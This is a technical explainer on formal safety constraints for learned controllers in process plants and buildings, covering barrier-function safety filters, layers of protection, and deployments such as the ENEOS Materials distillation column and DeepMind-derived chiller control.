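# Formal safety constraints on learned controllers in factories, process plants and warehouses

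## What a formal safety constraint is and how it is attached to a learned controller

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine and sends back commands, such as to open a valve further or turn a wheel more slowly. Engineers write the rules of most industrial controllers by hand, but a learned controller gets its behaviour from training, either on records of how a plant has run or in a simulation of the plant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands, receives a numerical reward or penalty for what follows, and shifts towards the commands that lead to higher rewards. Trial and error on a live chemical plant is dangerous, so engineers typically train the program on a simulated one, as *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) notes.

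A formal safety constraint is a limit written precisely enough for a machine to check. For example, "do not overheat the reactor" becomes a formal constraint when it is written as "reactor temperature at or below 150 °C", because a computer can compare the measured temperature with that limit.

Learned controllers now run a distillation column, some chiller plants and some robots, and engineers apply constraints of this kind to them. Such controllers are still unusual. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that strict safety and stability requirements have kept real deployments rare in chemical processing and similar industries. Much of the practical experience with written limits therefore comes from plants without learned controllers, such as refineries, where operators have worked with these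 limits for decades.

### Limits on commands and limits on outcomes

An action constraint limits what the controller may command, such as a valve opening between 20 and 80 per cent or a motor speed of no more than 1,500 revolutions a minute. A program can check each command against the limit before it goes out and adjust any command that breaks it.

A state constraint limits what the plant or robot does in response to a command. The state is the list of quantities that describe the machine at one moment, such as temperatures, levels, positions and speeds. A program can predict a future temperature but cannot check it until a sensor measures it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same divide in electricity grids, where bounding the commands is straightforward but finding commands that keep the next state within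 its limits is the main difficulty.

A machine can satisfy every constraint now and still have no way of satisfying them a second later. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a small simulated car on a race track as their running example. The car may travel at up to 1.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs about 1.1 m to slow from top speed to a crawl. If it is half a metre from the edge of the track and heading straight for it at top speed, it is still on the track and within its speed limit, but no command can stop it from leaving the track.

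Control engineers therefore look for a smaller region inside the permitted one, containing only states from which the available commands can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. They call such a region control invariant. When Wang and colleagues computed it for the car, it shrank away from the track's edges as the speed rose.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A constraint can be stated without specifying how reliably the controller must satisfy it. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of reliability, and much confusion about "safe" learned controllers comes from mixing them up.

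The weakest level merely encourages the controller to respect the constraint, or bounds its violations on average. In reinforcement learning the usual form is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard description of step-by-step control: the machine is in state x, the controller issues command u, and the next state depends on those two and on chance. The constrained version adds a budget for violations. With the budget written as B, the formula that Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give for it is

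E[ c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + c(x₂, u₂) + … ] ≤ B

Here c measures the violation at one step (for example, 1 if the temperature is over its limit and 0 otherwise), and E means the average over many runs. A variant divides the sum by the number of steps, which turns the budget into a rate.

An allowance of one violation per 100 hours permits about 88 violations in a year of 8,760 hours, and they can all fall in the same week. The average also doesn't have to hold at each plant. Suppose there are 100 identical plants, and each hour over the limit counts as one violation. If 99 plants never exceed the limit and one exceeds it all year, the average is 87.6 violations per plant, which is within the allowance. The formula also treats a violation of one degree the same as one of fifty, unless the designer of c has given the larger one a higher value. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) say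 in a footnote in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that constraints on the average are "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

Soft constraints are used mainly because they are easy to train with. A common method penalizes the program for each violation and raises the penalty for as long as violations exceed the allowed limit. This needs no explicit model of the plant, since the program learns what is dangerous by committing violations. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft constraint. For some quantities, an average is also the right thing to limit. Su and colleagues mention energy storage and load scheduling, where a brief excursion does no harm if the long-run average is acceptable, but they add that most limits in a power system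 must hold at every instant.

A stronger guarantee attaches a probability to the constraint. Bloor and colleagues write it as P[xₜ ∈ Xₜ] ≥ 1 − δₜ, meaning that at time t the state lies in the allowed set Xₜ with a probability of at least 1 − δₜ. The same probability gives a much weaker guarantee when it applies to each step than when it applies to a whole run. Suppose a controller acts once a minute and has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying within its limits each time. If the chances are independent, the probability of a day without a violation is 0.999 to the power of 1,440, or about 24 per cent. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that the machine stay in the safe set over the entire run with probability 1 − δ.

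The strongest guarantee is that the constraint holds at every step under any disturbance within an agreed range. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends this guarantee where a single violation would be catastrophic. The review notes that it requires an accurate model and a calculation that always has a solution, and that it reduces performance somewhat because the controller has to keep a margin from the limit. One machine can have constraints with different levels of guarantee. Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on commands are typically hard, while limits on the state may be soft.

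Model-free reinforcement learning provides no safety guarantees by itself. Schoellig and colleagues list its guarantees as "none intrinsic" in their table of methods. To reach the strongest level of safety, engineers have to add something to the learned controller, usually a filter on its output.

### The safety filter

A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine, and changes or blocks any command that would break a constraint. Wang and colleagues divide it into a monitor that tests the proposed command, a fallback controller that can hold the machine in the safe region, and a rule for intervening. The crudest rule is to run the learned controller until the machine reaches the edge of the safe region, then switch to the fallback. This interferes as rarely as possible, but if the learned controller keeps pushing towards the edge, control switches back and forth between the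 two controllers and the machine jerks.

A smoother rule treats the correction as an optimisation problem. Let u_L be the command from the learned controller. The filter sends the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_L‖² subject to the safety condition

Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's proposal. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

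What remains is to write the condition so that a computer can check it many times a second without exploring every possible future. A control barrier function does this. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows, so the machine may approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets close. At the edge, h may not fall any further. The simplest choice for α is a constant a multiplied by h.

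Consider a robot driving towards a person who is standing still. Let d be the distance between them and d_min the smallest distance that the rules permit. A natural choice is h = d − d_min. If the robot approaches at speed v, then h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ a(d − d_min)

With a = 1 per second, d = 2 m and d_min = 0.5 m, the cap is 1.5 m/s. The filter passes a 1.2 m/s command from the learned controller unchanged and reduces a 2 m/s command to 1.5 m/s. The cap is 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1 m and zero at 0.5 m. A robot that starts 2 m away and drives exactly at the cap is 0.55 m above the minimum distance after one second and about 7 cm above it after three, and this margin never reaches zero.

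Choosing the constant a is as much a matter of preference as of safety. With a = 3 per second, the speed cap at 2 m is 4.5 m/s, so the filter would slow a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s only within the last metre. The formal guarantee is the same, but the person in front of the robot may feel less safe.

Checking the condition takes little computation, but finding a valid h for a complicated machine is hard, and Wang and colleagues say no universal method exists. One can compute the largest safe region numerically by laying a grid over all possible states. The car on the race track has five state variables, so ten grid points for each make 100,000 cells, which is easy to compute. The simulated distillation column in Rosenthal's *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) has 82 state variables, so the same grid would need 10⁸² cells.

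Predictive safety filters plan while the machine runs, so they don't need the grid. Schoellig and colleagues describe a filter that searches for a short sequence of commands that satisfies every constraint and brings the machine to a small region where a simple controller can hold it indefinitely. The filter chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the one the learned controller proposed. It sends that first command, then repeats the search at the next step. If the proposed command can start such a sequence, the filter sends it unchanged.

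Filters can also help during training. Schoellig and colleagues trained a program to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. They limited where the cart could go and kept a barrier-function filter in place throughout. The filtered program stayed within the limit and reached good performance in fewer trials than the unfiltered one.

Some correction layers between controller and machine come without a proof. The one that Durkin and colleagues built for a simulated polymerisation reactor is a neural network that assigns a penalty to each possible command and nudges the learned controller's choice towards one with a lower penalty. They found that it improved control, and they consider it an advantage that it needs no explicit set of constraints. It may be a good component, but without an explicit constraint there is no stated limit to verify, so it gives no guarantee at any of the three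 levels.

### What every proof assumes

A proof about a safety filter is a proof about a mathematical model of the machine. Brunke and colleagues note that the guarantees can only come from the assumptions built into the problem. Every such proof needs four assumptions, and the robot with its speed cap of 1.5 m/s can violate each of them.

The model must be correct. The calculation above assumed that the person was standing still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes v ≤ a(d − d_min) − 1.6. At a distance of 2 m the cap is then −0.1 m/s, so the robot should be backing away at 0.1 m/s or more. A filter that doesn't account for the walking would still permit 1.5 m/s forwards, and the gap would close at 3.1 m/s. Robust versions of the method prove safety for every disturbance up to a stated size, which here means every walking speed up to some maximum. The robot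 then has to behave around everyone as if they might walk towards it at that maximum speed. The model must also account for timing, because the condition applies at every instant, whereas a computer issues a command and holds it until the next cycle. A robot that held 1.5 m/s for two seconds would travel 3 m and hit a person standing 2 m away. Real filters update far more often than that, but Wang and colleagues warn that designers have to account for what happens between updates.

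The measurements must also be correct. Brunke and colleagues acknowledge that their review assumes the state is available and does not cover how to estimate it. If the robot's sensor overestimates distance by 0.3 m, a filter that stops the robot at a measured distance of 0.5 m will stop it at a true distance of 0.2 m, and the filter's calculations will not detect the error. Some filters include a margin for a stated sensor error, which helps as long as the true error stays below the stated one.

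The machine also needs enough actuator authority, meaning brakes, motors or valves strong enough to carry out the correction. The example assumed the robot could change speed instantly. If it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. With a person 2 m away, it would still be moving at 0.5 m/s when it reached them. So h = d − d_min is not a valid barrier function for this robot. A better function also subtracts the braking distance, which limits this robot to about 1.2 m/s at 2 m. Wang and colleagues note that limits on the available commands complicate the design of barrier functions in general.

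Finally, the constraint must capture the hazard. A rule about the distance to the robot's body does not protect people from a long pipe the robot is carrying. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give an example from robot hands, noting that a gripper can close without securing the cup. The constraint "lift only when the gripper is closed" could therefore be satisfied every time while the robot still drops cups. This is probably the hardest of the four assumptions to test, because a controller that satisfies the formula will pass every check of it, even if the formula misses the hazard.

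Safety engineers try to write such assumptions down. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the "operational design domain", a statement of the conditions and behaviour under which people can expect a system to operate safely. Outside those conditions the proof no longer applies, even if the filter keeps running. Su and colleagues note that in power grids, constraints that hold in theory may fail in deployment because the simulation differs from the real grid.

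### The layers of a plant

Process plants use several layers of control and protection rather than relying on any single proof or device. Each layer is meant to stop problems that the layer below it did not.

Basic control is at the bottom. It uses simple controllers, mostly of a type called PID. Each controller compares one measurement with its target value, the setpoint, and adjusts a valve or pump to reduce the error between them. PID controllers respond to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

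The next layer, supervisory control, chooses the setpoints. Its standard tool is model predictive control. At every step, a program uses a model of the process to calculate the best sequence of moves over a fixed horizon, subject to explicit limits on commands and states. It applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. The predictive safety filter described above works in the same way, but with a different goal. Since the limits are part of the calculation, the controller can run a plant close to them, which is often more profitable. Durkin and colleagues cite a polyethylene producer that used such a controller with an economic optimiser to cut the time for switching between products by 25 to 50 per cent and raise throughput by 7 per cent.

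Model predictive control often allows its written limits to be exceeded. If the limits were strict and a disturbance had already pushed the temperature over its limit, no sequence of moves would satisfy every constraint and the calculation would have no solution. Designers therefore let the program exceed a limit by some amount ε and add a penalty, usually with one term proportional to ε and another to its square. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, for well-behaved (convex) problems, a large enough proportional penalty makes the program exceed a limit only when it has no alternative. With a smaller penalty, the program may exceed a limit it could have met if doing so improves the rest of the objective.

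The next layer is alarms, which tell the operator that something has left its normal range. The operator is the layer after that. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, assumes in *Control systems* that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may improve to one in a hundred.

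If the operator does not or cannot act, an interlock acts automatically at a fixed limit, for example by closing a valve or cutting the power, whatever the controller commands. (HSE calls this a trip and uses "interlock" only for a lock that prevents a dangerous command, but many engineers use "interlock" for both.) The last layer is physical and consists of relief valves that open under pressure, discs designed to burst, and walls to contain a spill. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* places emergency response by the plant and the community after these.

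Because the layers act one after another, safety engineers multiply the layers' chances of failure. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists one failure in a hundred demands for a relief valve and one in ten for basic control. Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure begins once a year, and only a relief valve and an operator who fails one time in ten can stop it. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a thousand years.

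That proviso is essential. CCPS's *Safety is built in layers. Make sure they are in place* (2019), a safety bulletin for plant staff, describes a 1999 explosion at an alumina plant that injured 29 people. The plant had been designed with several layers of protection, but on the day, the pressure control was in manual mode, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled relief valves because they leaked. These failures shared one cause, which was that the slurry set solid if it stopped moving and the site had fallen into the habit of switching off safeguards to keep it moving. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would therefore have understated the risk.

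A learned controller usually sits in the supervisory layer, where it writes setpoints for the existing, unchanged basic controllers. Bloor and colleagues also describe learned programs that tune the underlying PID controllers, and others that set economic targets for a model predictive controller. In all these roles the learned controller is part of the plant's ordinary control system, which limits the reliability anyone can claim for it. Under HSE's guidance, nobody may claim a failure rate better than one in 100,000 hours, or roughly one in eleven years, for a control system unless they treat it as a safety system and provide all the evidence that requires. The limit of one violation per 100 hours is a thousand times looser, although a violation need not be a dangerous failure.

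HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, including their sensors, wiring and power supply. A safety filter that runs on the controller's computer and reads the controller's sensors will fail when they do. Such a filter can still make the learned controller behave much better, but an analyst probably can't count it as a separate layer of protection and multiply its failure rate by those of the other layers.

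In Rosenthal's simulated column, a language model served as the supervisory controller. Every five minutes it proposed purity targets for the two products, while the lower-level controllers stayed unchanged. Before a proposal took effect, a rule-based gate copied the state of the column, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the result against nine constraints. If any constraint failed, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted target. The language model was better than conventional model predictive control at moving the column to unusual operating points, but its accumulated error in rejecting disturbances was about ten times as large.

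The gate corrected 318 actively harmful proposals. But 534 of its 590 interventions in the main statistical test occurred when the column's target purity was exactly at a safety limit, where almost anything counts as a violation. At first, even rounding errors of about one part in a hundred million counted, until Rosenthal added a small tolerance. At one operating point, the gate still blocked the first proposal every time. Rosenthal advises designing the target, the limits and the blocking rule together.

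## A distillation column run by reinforcement learning at ENEOS Materials

Since 2022 a learned controller has set two valves on a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, so the earliest accounts of the project refer to JSR. The controller came from Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of industrial control systems.

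### A task that conventional control had not solved

A distillation column needs heat to boil the liquid inside it. At Yokkaichi, some of this heat is waste heat from other processes, and a boiler supplies the rest as steam. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that waste heat is cheaper but its supply varies. The operators had to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid in the column at a steady level, because swings in the level can spoil the butadiene. Rain or snow made this harder by suddenly changing the air temperature.

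The operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, around the clock. Staff had tried to automate the valves with the plant's existing control system and with advanced process control (the industry's term for model predictive control and similar methods), but they said in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that neither worked.

At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at ENEOS Materials, described how the team chose this column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, the team looked for a process in which operators still intervened often, with a clear objective, useful data and a real effect on quality and energy use. It did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked. The choice probably also made the project safer,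 because the operators had been running the column by hand every day and could go back to doing so if they switched the learned controller off.

### Learning from about 30 trials

Yokogawa developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, write in *Smart control, real impact* that FKDPP learned to control simulated distillation in about 30 trials, whereas common reinforcement learning methods need a large number. A trial here is presumably a whole simulated run with many commands in it.

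Dynamic policy programming is the part that keeps the learning stable. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing commands, written as a probability π(u | x) for each command u in each state x. After each round of trials, the program has an estimate Q(x, u) of the total reward that follows command u in state x. With few trials these estimates are poor, and a program that always switched to the command with the highest estimate would lurch from one policy to another. Dynamic policy programming adds a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The best new policy under that penalty is

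π_new(u | x) ∝ π_old(u | x) · exp(η Q(x, u))

Here η sets how strongly the program reacts to new estimates. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the program can open a valve slightly or close it slightly, each with a probability of 50 per cent, and η = 0.5. In a first round of noisy trials, opening earns an estimated one unit of reward more than closing. The odds of opening rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, so its probability rises to 62 per cent. If closing is ahead by one unit in the next round, the probability returns to 50 per cent. A program that always picked the action with the higher estimated reward would have switched from always opening to always closing.

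The kernel is a formula for how similar two states are. The program uses it to estimate the value of a command in a new state from what happened in similar states it has already visited, so it doesn't have to visit every state. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on the number of states visited rather than the number of possible states.

The factorial part splits a joint command into separate choices. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations, but ten valves have almost ten million. A program that learns preferences for each of the ten valves separately needs only 50 entries per state. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a method closely related to FKDPP that combines the same three ideas with a faster kernel calculation. The method learned a stable policy in a commercial simulator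 of a chemical plant without any prior model of the process.

Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on FKDPP, credited the small number of trials with making reinforcement learning commercially feasible for Yokogawa (2023). Donepudi and colleagues emphasise the risk and cost of each trial on a real process. At Yokkaichi, the program learned in a simulator, where a bad command harms nobody, so the benefit of needing few trials was probably faster revision. Engineers returned the controller to training when they could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, and short training made each round quicker. Short training does not make the simulator more accurate, so the team still had to test the controller on the real column.

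### From advice to control

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. Engineers built a dynamic model of the column from design information and plant data, and trained the controller on it. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then ran the controller against records of past operation to check whether it was stable and how it responded when problems had occurred. Next, they ran it on live data, checked stability and product quality, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

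For the next six months, the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. Sakura said this long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the controller.

The operators were in effect acting as a safety filter. This made the test safe, but it also meant that the column ran only on recommendations they had accepted. If they rejected one in twenty, the six months produced no evidence about what those settings would have done, and under automatic control nobody would be there to reject them. The companies' accounts do not include a count of rejected recommendations, which would show how large this gap was.

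On January 17, 2022, the controller began to operate the valves itself. It set the valve openings directly instead of sending setpoints to PID controllers. It ran on a separate computer linked to the plant's control system. Staff had planned what to do if it malfunctioned, and operators could stop it and return to conventional operation.

One member of the production team recalled that operators phoned several times during the first 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because the controller was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Evidently, they had not learned everything it might do from its six months of advice.

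Nobody took over, so the answer was presumably to leave the controller on. The operators may have been right to ask, since stopping a controller unnecessarily can also upset a plant. But they apparently did not feel free to stop it without asking, and a safeguard that depends on operators stepping in is weaker if they have to call someone first. The companies had also defined success in advance as at least 30 days entirely under the learned controller, which gave everyone a reason not to interrupt it.

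### Limits outside the controller

Reinforcement learning still has trouble with hard constraints, which *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes as a major challenge in process control. Matsubara said that the Yokkaichi team put knowledge of the process into the reward function, which teaches the controller what to aim for. The team set the firm limits outside the reward function. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Rule-based limits restricted what the controller could do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed as they were.

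The most specific public description of those limits is in a set of worked examples that Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) published in 2021, when the controller was still only giving advice. The JSR project's first safety requirement was that the system should not cause operating conditions beyond the equipment's allowable specifications. The engineers were to meet this requirement by limiting the controller's output to a corresponding range.

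The requirement is a state constraint, but the limit on the output is an action constraint, and keeping within the limit doesn't guarantee that the requirement is met. For example, a vessel that normally holds 10 cubic metres of liquid might take in 20 cubic metres an hour and let out 19, with both valves set within their permitted ranges. After half an hour it would hold 5 per cent more than it should, and it would keep filling. The level itself therefore has to be monitored. At Yokkaichi this was done partly by the learned controller, which aimed to keep the level within 5 per cent of its target, and partly by the operators and the alarms. FDMA's diagram shows the alarms and interlocks as independent of the learned system, so they could still act if the controller was wrong.

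The same set of examples includes a system from the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks that also had to indicate when the plant moved outside the range of conditions covered in training. The only requirement listed in the JSR example is stable output under various conditions. Such a warning would have been useful at Yokkaichi, because operators who see an unfamiliar valve movement need to know whether the controller has found a better method or is acting outside the conditions it trained on.

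These examples accompany a government guideline on the reliability of AI in plant safety. As FDMA explains, the guideline divides quality into three levels. "Quality in use" covers what the whole system must achieve, "external quality" what the learned component must output, and "internal quality" the properties of the component itself. A Yokogawa executive told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* that the company had checked the controller against the guideline. The guideline gave the engineers a structured list of questions, but the check was not an independent review, because Yokogawa's project leader and his counterpart at the plant's owner had both sat on the committee that wrote the guideline.

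Engineers can also build limits into the training. Zhan, Xu and colleagues did this in *DeepThermal* (2022), a system for improving combustion in coal-fired power plants, which they deployed at four plants in China. The system learned offline from historical records and from a simulator trained on those records. They filtered the simulated data to keep the system from relying on the simulator where it was unreliable. They also treated the task as a constrained Markov decision process, which allows violations up to a set limit.

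Constraint costs of this kind shape what the controller proposes, so it should reach its outer limits less often. But they offer only the weakest of the three levels of guarantee, and they depend on the training data being right. Limits outside the controller, like those at Yokkaichi, still apply when the training was wrong. A plant could reasonably use both methods.

Engineers can also count how often an outside limit acts, which helps show how much the controller depends on it. None of the accounts of Yokkaichi from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa give that count, either for the rule-based limits or for the alarms and interlocks. What the companies have reported would be consistent with the limits changing no commands in four years, because the controller had learned to stay within them, or with the limits changing several commands a day. Rosenthal's paper on the simulated column does include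 such a count.

### Results at Yokkaichi

The first run lasted 35 days and ended on February 21, 2022, when the plant shut down for annual maintenance. Operators never had to take over from the controller, and the column made no off-spec product. An operator adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that period.

This was an achievement on a task that conventional control had not managed, but 840 hours is too short to establish a low failure rate. If the controller's true rate were one takeover every 280 hours, or about every 12 days, an 840-hour run would average three takeovers, and the chance of none would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The run is therefore good evidence against a higher rate, but it can't show that the rate is much lower.

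Hasegawa wrote that the product from the 35 days was as good as that from average periods of normal operation, and that before the project the column had made on-spec product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets. The controller therefore seems only to have matched the operators on quality over those five weeks.

The companies report that over about a year of operation, with outside temperatures varying by about 40 °C, the controller cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant's steam. A reduction is easy to believe, since operators had been balancing two valves by hand and a computer can adjust both together. Its exact size is harder to judge because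 the companies give no tonnages and don't say how they adjusted for changes in weather, feedstock or the supply of waste heat.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa described this as the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, based on a search of public sources by the firm IoT Analytics. By 2026 the controller had been in service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no problems related to it.

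Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the same controller was used throughout. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. Donepudi and colleagues say that it resumed without retraining. But Yokogawa's case study says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown, and that engineers had modified it using data from the earlier run. These accounts conflict unless they refer to different shutdowns. If the case study is right, the year of results came from the revised version, not the one that ran for the 35 days.

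This affects how much the long record can prove. If one unchanged controller had run without a failure for four years, or about 35,000 hours, the same calculation as before would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate worse than about one in 11,700 hours. Demonstrating HSE's limit for an ordinary control system, one failure in 100,000 hours, from operation alone would take about 34 years without a failure. Each new version weakens the case for counting the earlier hours. The record also reflects the controller, limits, operators and interlocks working together, so it cannot show how the controller would have performed alone.

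Staff at ENEOS Materials want to hold the level within about 2 per cent of its target instead of 5. They are building a new model, with the current one as a backup. They would also like to use the algorithm in the polymerisation plant downstream, which they expect to be more difficult.

Operators may become less able to run the column by hand over the same period. The company says it is automating partly because experienced staff are retiring. An operator who joined in 2023 may never have balanced the two valves by hand every 15 minutes, and would have to do it for the first time when the controller failed. Regular practice at running the column manually would help, but would lose some of the steam savings.

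### Several learned controllers at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application of FKDPP at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers, which Yokogawa calls agents, work together to run acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the solution to drive the gases off so that the plant can reuse it. Circulating less solution saves steam and pumping power, but too low a flow leaves too much hydrogen sulphide in the natural gas.

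For Fadhili, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more sections, until they controlled the core of the process. The stages at Yokkaichi had instead moved one controller from advice to direct control. Yokogawa does not mention a period at Fadhili in which operators entered the agents' recommendations by hand.

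Adding sections one at a time makes faults easier to trace because engineers know what changed last, but they still need to test the agents together. Two controllers can each be stable alone and still disturb one another, for example if one raises the amine flow while the other reduces the steam that regenerates the amine.

In the first results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, ran more steadily and needed significantly fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa did not give the baseline period or the number of remaining interventions. The most important missing figure is the amount of hydrogen sulphide left in the treated gas, because a plant can save amine and steam by cleaning the gas less thoroughly. Nothing suggests that this happened at Fadhili, but the published savings don't rule it out.

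A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* gives the same figures and also describes the evaluation as unfinished. Neither company appears to have published the evaluation's results by December 2026.

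## Chiller plants run by a learned controller under 83 written constraints

Yokogawa and its customers have published little about the exact limits on their learned controllers. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have published more about theirs, which run cooling systems in data centres and other large buildings. Engineers and building managers wrote 83 constraints for one of these controllers, and the developers' account of that work is probably the most detailed one published.

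### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google gave its data centre operators a program that recommended ways to save energy on cooling. The operators said they had learned from it, for example to spread the cooling over more machines, but that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the program's successor, which operates the cooling equipment itself.

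Every five minutes, a program in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how various combinations of commands would change energy use and temperature, and the program drops any command it cannot rate as good with enough confidence. It checks its chosen commands against a list of safety constraints from the operators and sends them to the data centre. The data centre's local control system checks them against its own list before acting on them. This second check still works if the cloud program has a bug or holds an outdated copy of the limits, though probably not if a sensor is wrong.

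Operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rule-based control. The system also switches back automatically if the learned controller violates a constraint, and it does so gradually to avoid a sudden jump in commands to the equipment. Google initially kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later.

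Cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. Both figures compare the energy used per unit of cooling with the data centres' own record from before launch, so they may include the effect of anything else that has changed since.

This system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case without a public primary source that rules out predictive control, which Google had also used. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that learned to regulate a server floor after a few hours of exploration. But the team that later adapted the data centre system for commercial buildings describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the original.

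### Twelve settings every five minutes

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, and tested their learned controller at two sites (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One was a university where a single plant cooled several buildings. The other was a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

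Both sites had a chiller plant, which makes cold water for air conditioning. The chillers move heat from the building's water into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors, mostly through evaporation. If the towers use more power, the water in the second loop gets colder and the chillers need less. The balance that uses the least total power depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs.

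Hand-written rules normally set this balance. At one site, the rules kept the second loop's temperature setpoint constant. The learned controller, BCOOLER, usually chose a lower setpoint, and the whole plant used less power.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER used 50 sensor readings to choose 12 settings, including the number of chillers, pumps and towers to run, the temperature setpoint of each chiller and the water flow. Existing controllers then carried out these settings, so BCOOLER was part of the plant's supervisory layer. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

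Of the 83 constraints, 59 were action constraints, such as a maximum setpoint for a chiller. The other 24 were state constraints, which the team calls observation constraints. A typical one might require a certain water temperature sensor to read no higher than 45°F (about 7°C) over the next 15 minutes.

### From 100,000 candidates to one command

For each decision, the program built candidate commands by generating values for each setting, most of them close to the current value and a few further away, and combining them. Even four values for each continuous setting would give about ten million combinations, so the program abandoned a partial combination as soon as it broke an action constraint. This left up to 100,000 candidates, all of which satisfied the 59 action constraints.

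The state constraints required a prediction. Ten neural networks of the same design each predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained quantities over the next 15 minutes. They had learned from the same records, but each had started from different random values and received the data in a different order. For an upper limit u, a candidate survived only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation.

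Suppose the limit is 45°F. If the networks' mean prediction is 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the sum is 44.9°F and the candidate passes. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.6°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the program rejects the candidate. The networks' predictions tend to differ more for commands unlike those in their training data, so the rule keeps the controller further from its limits for those commands.

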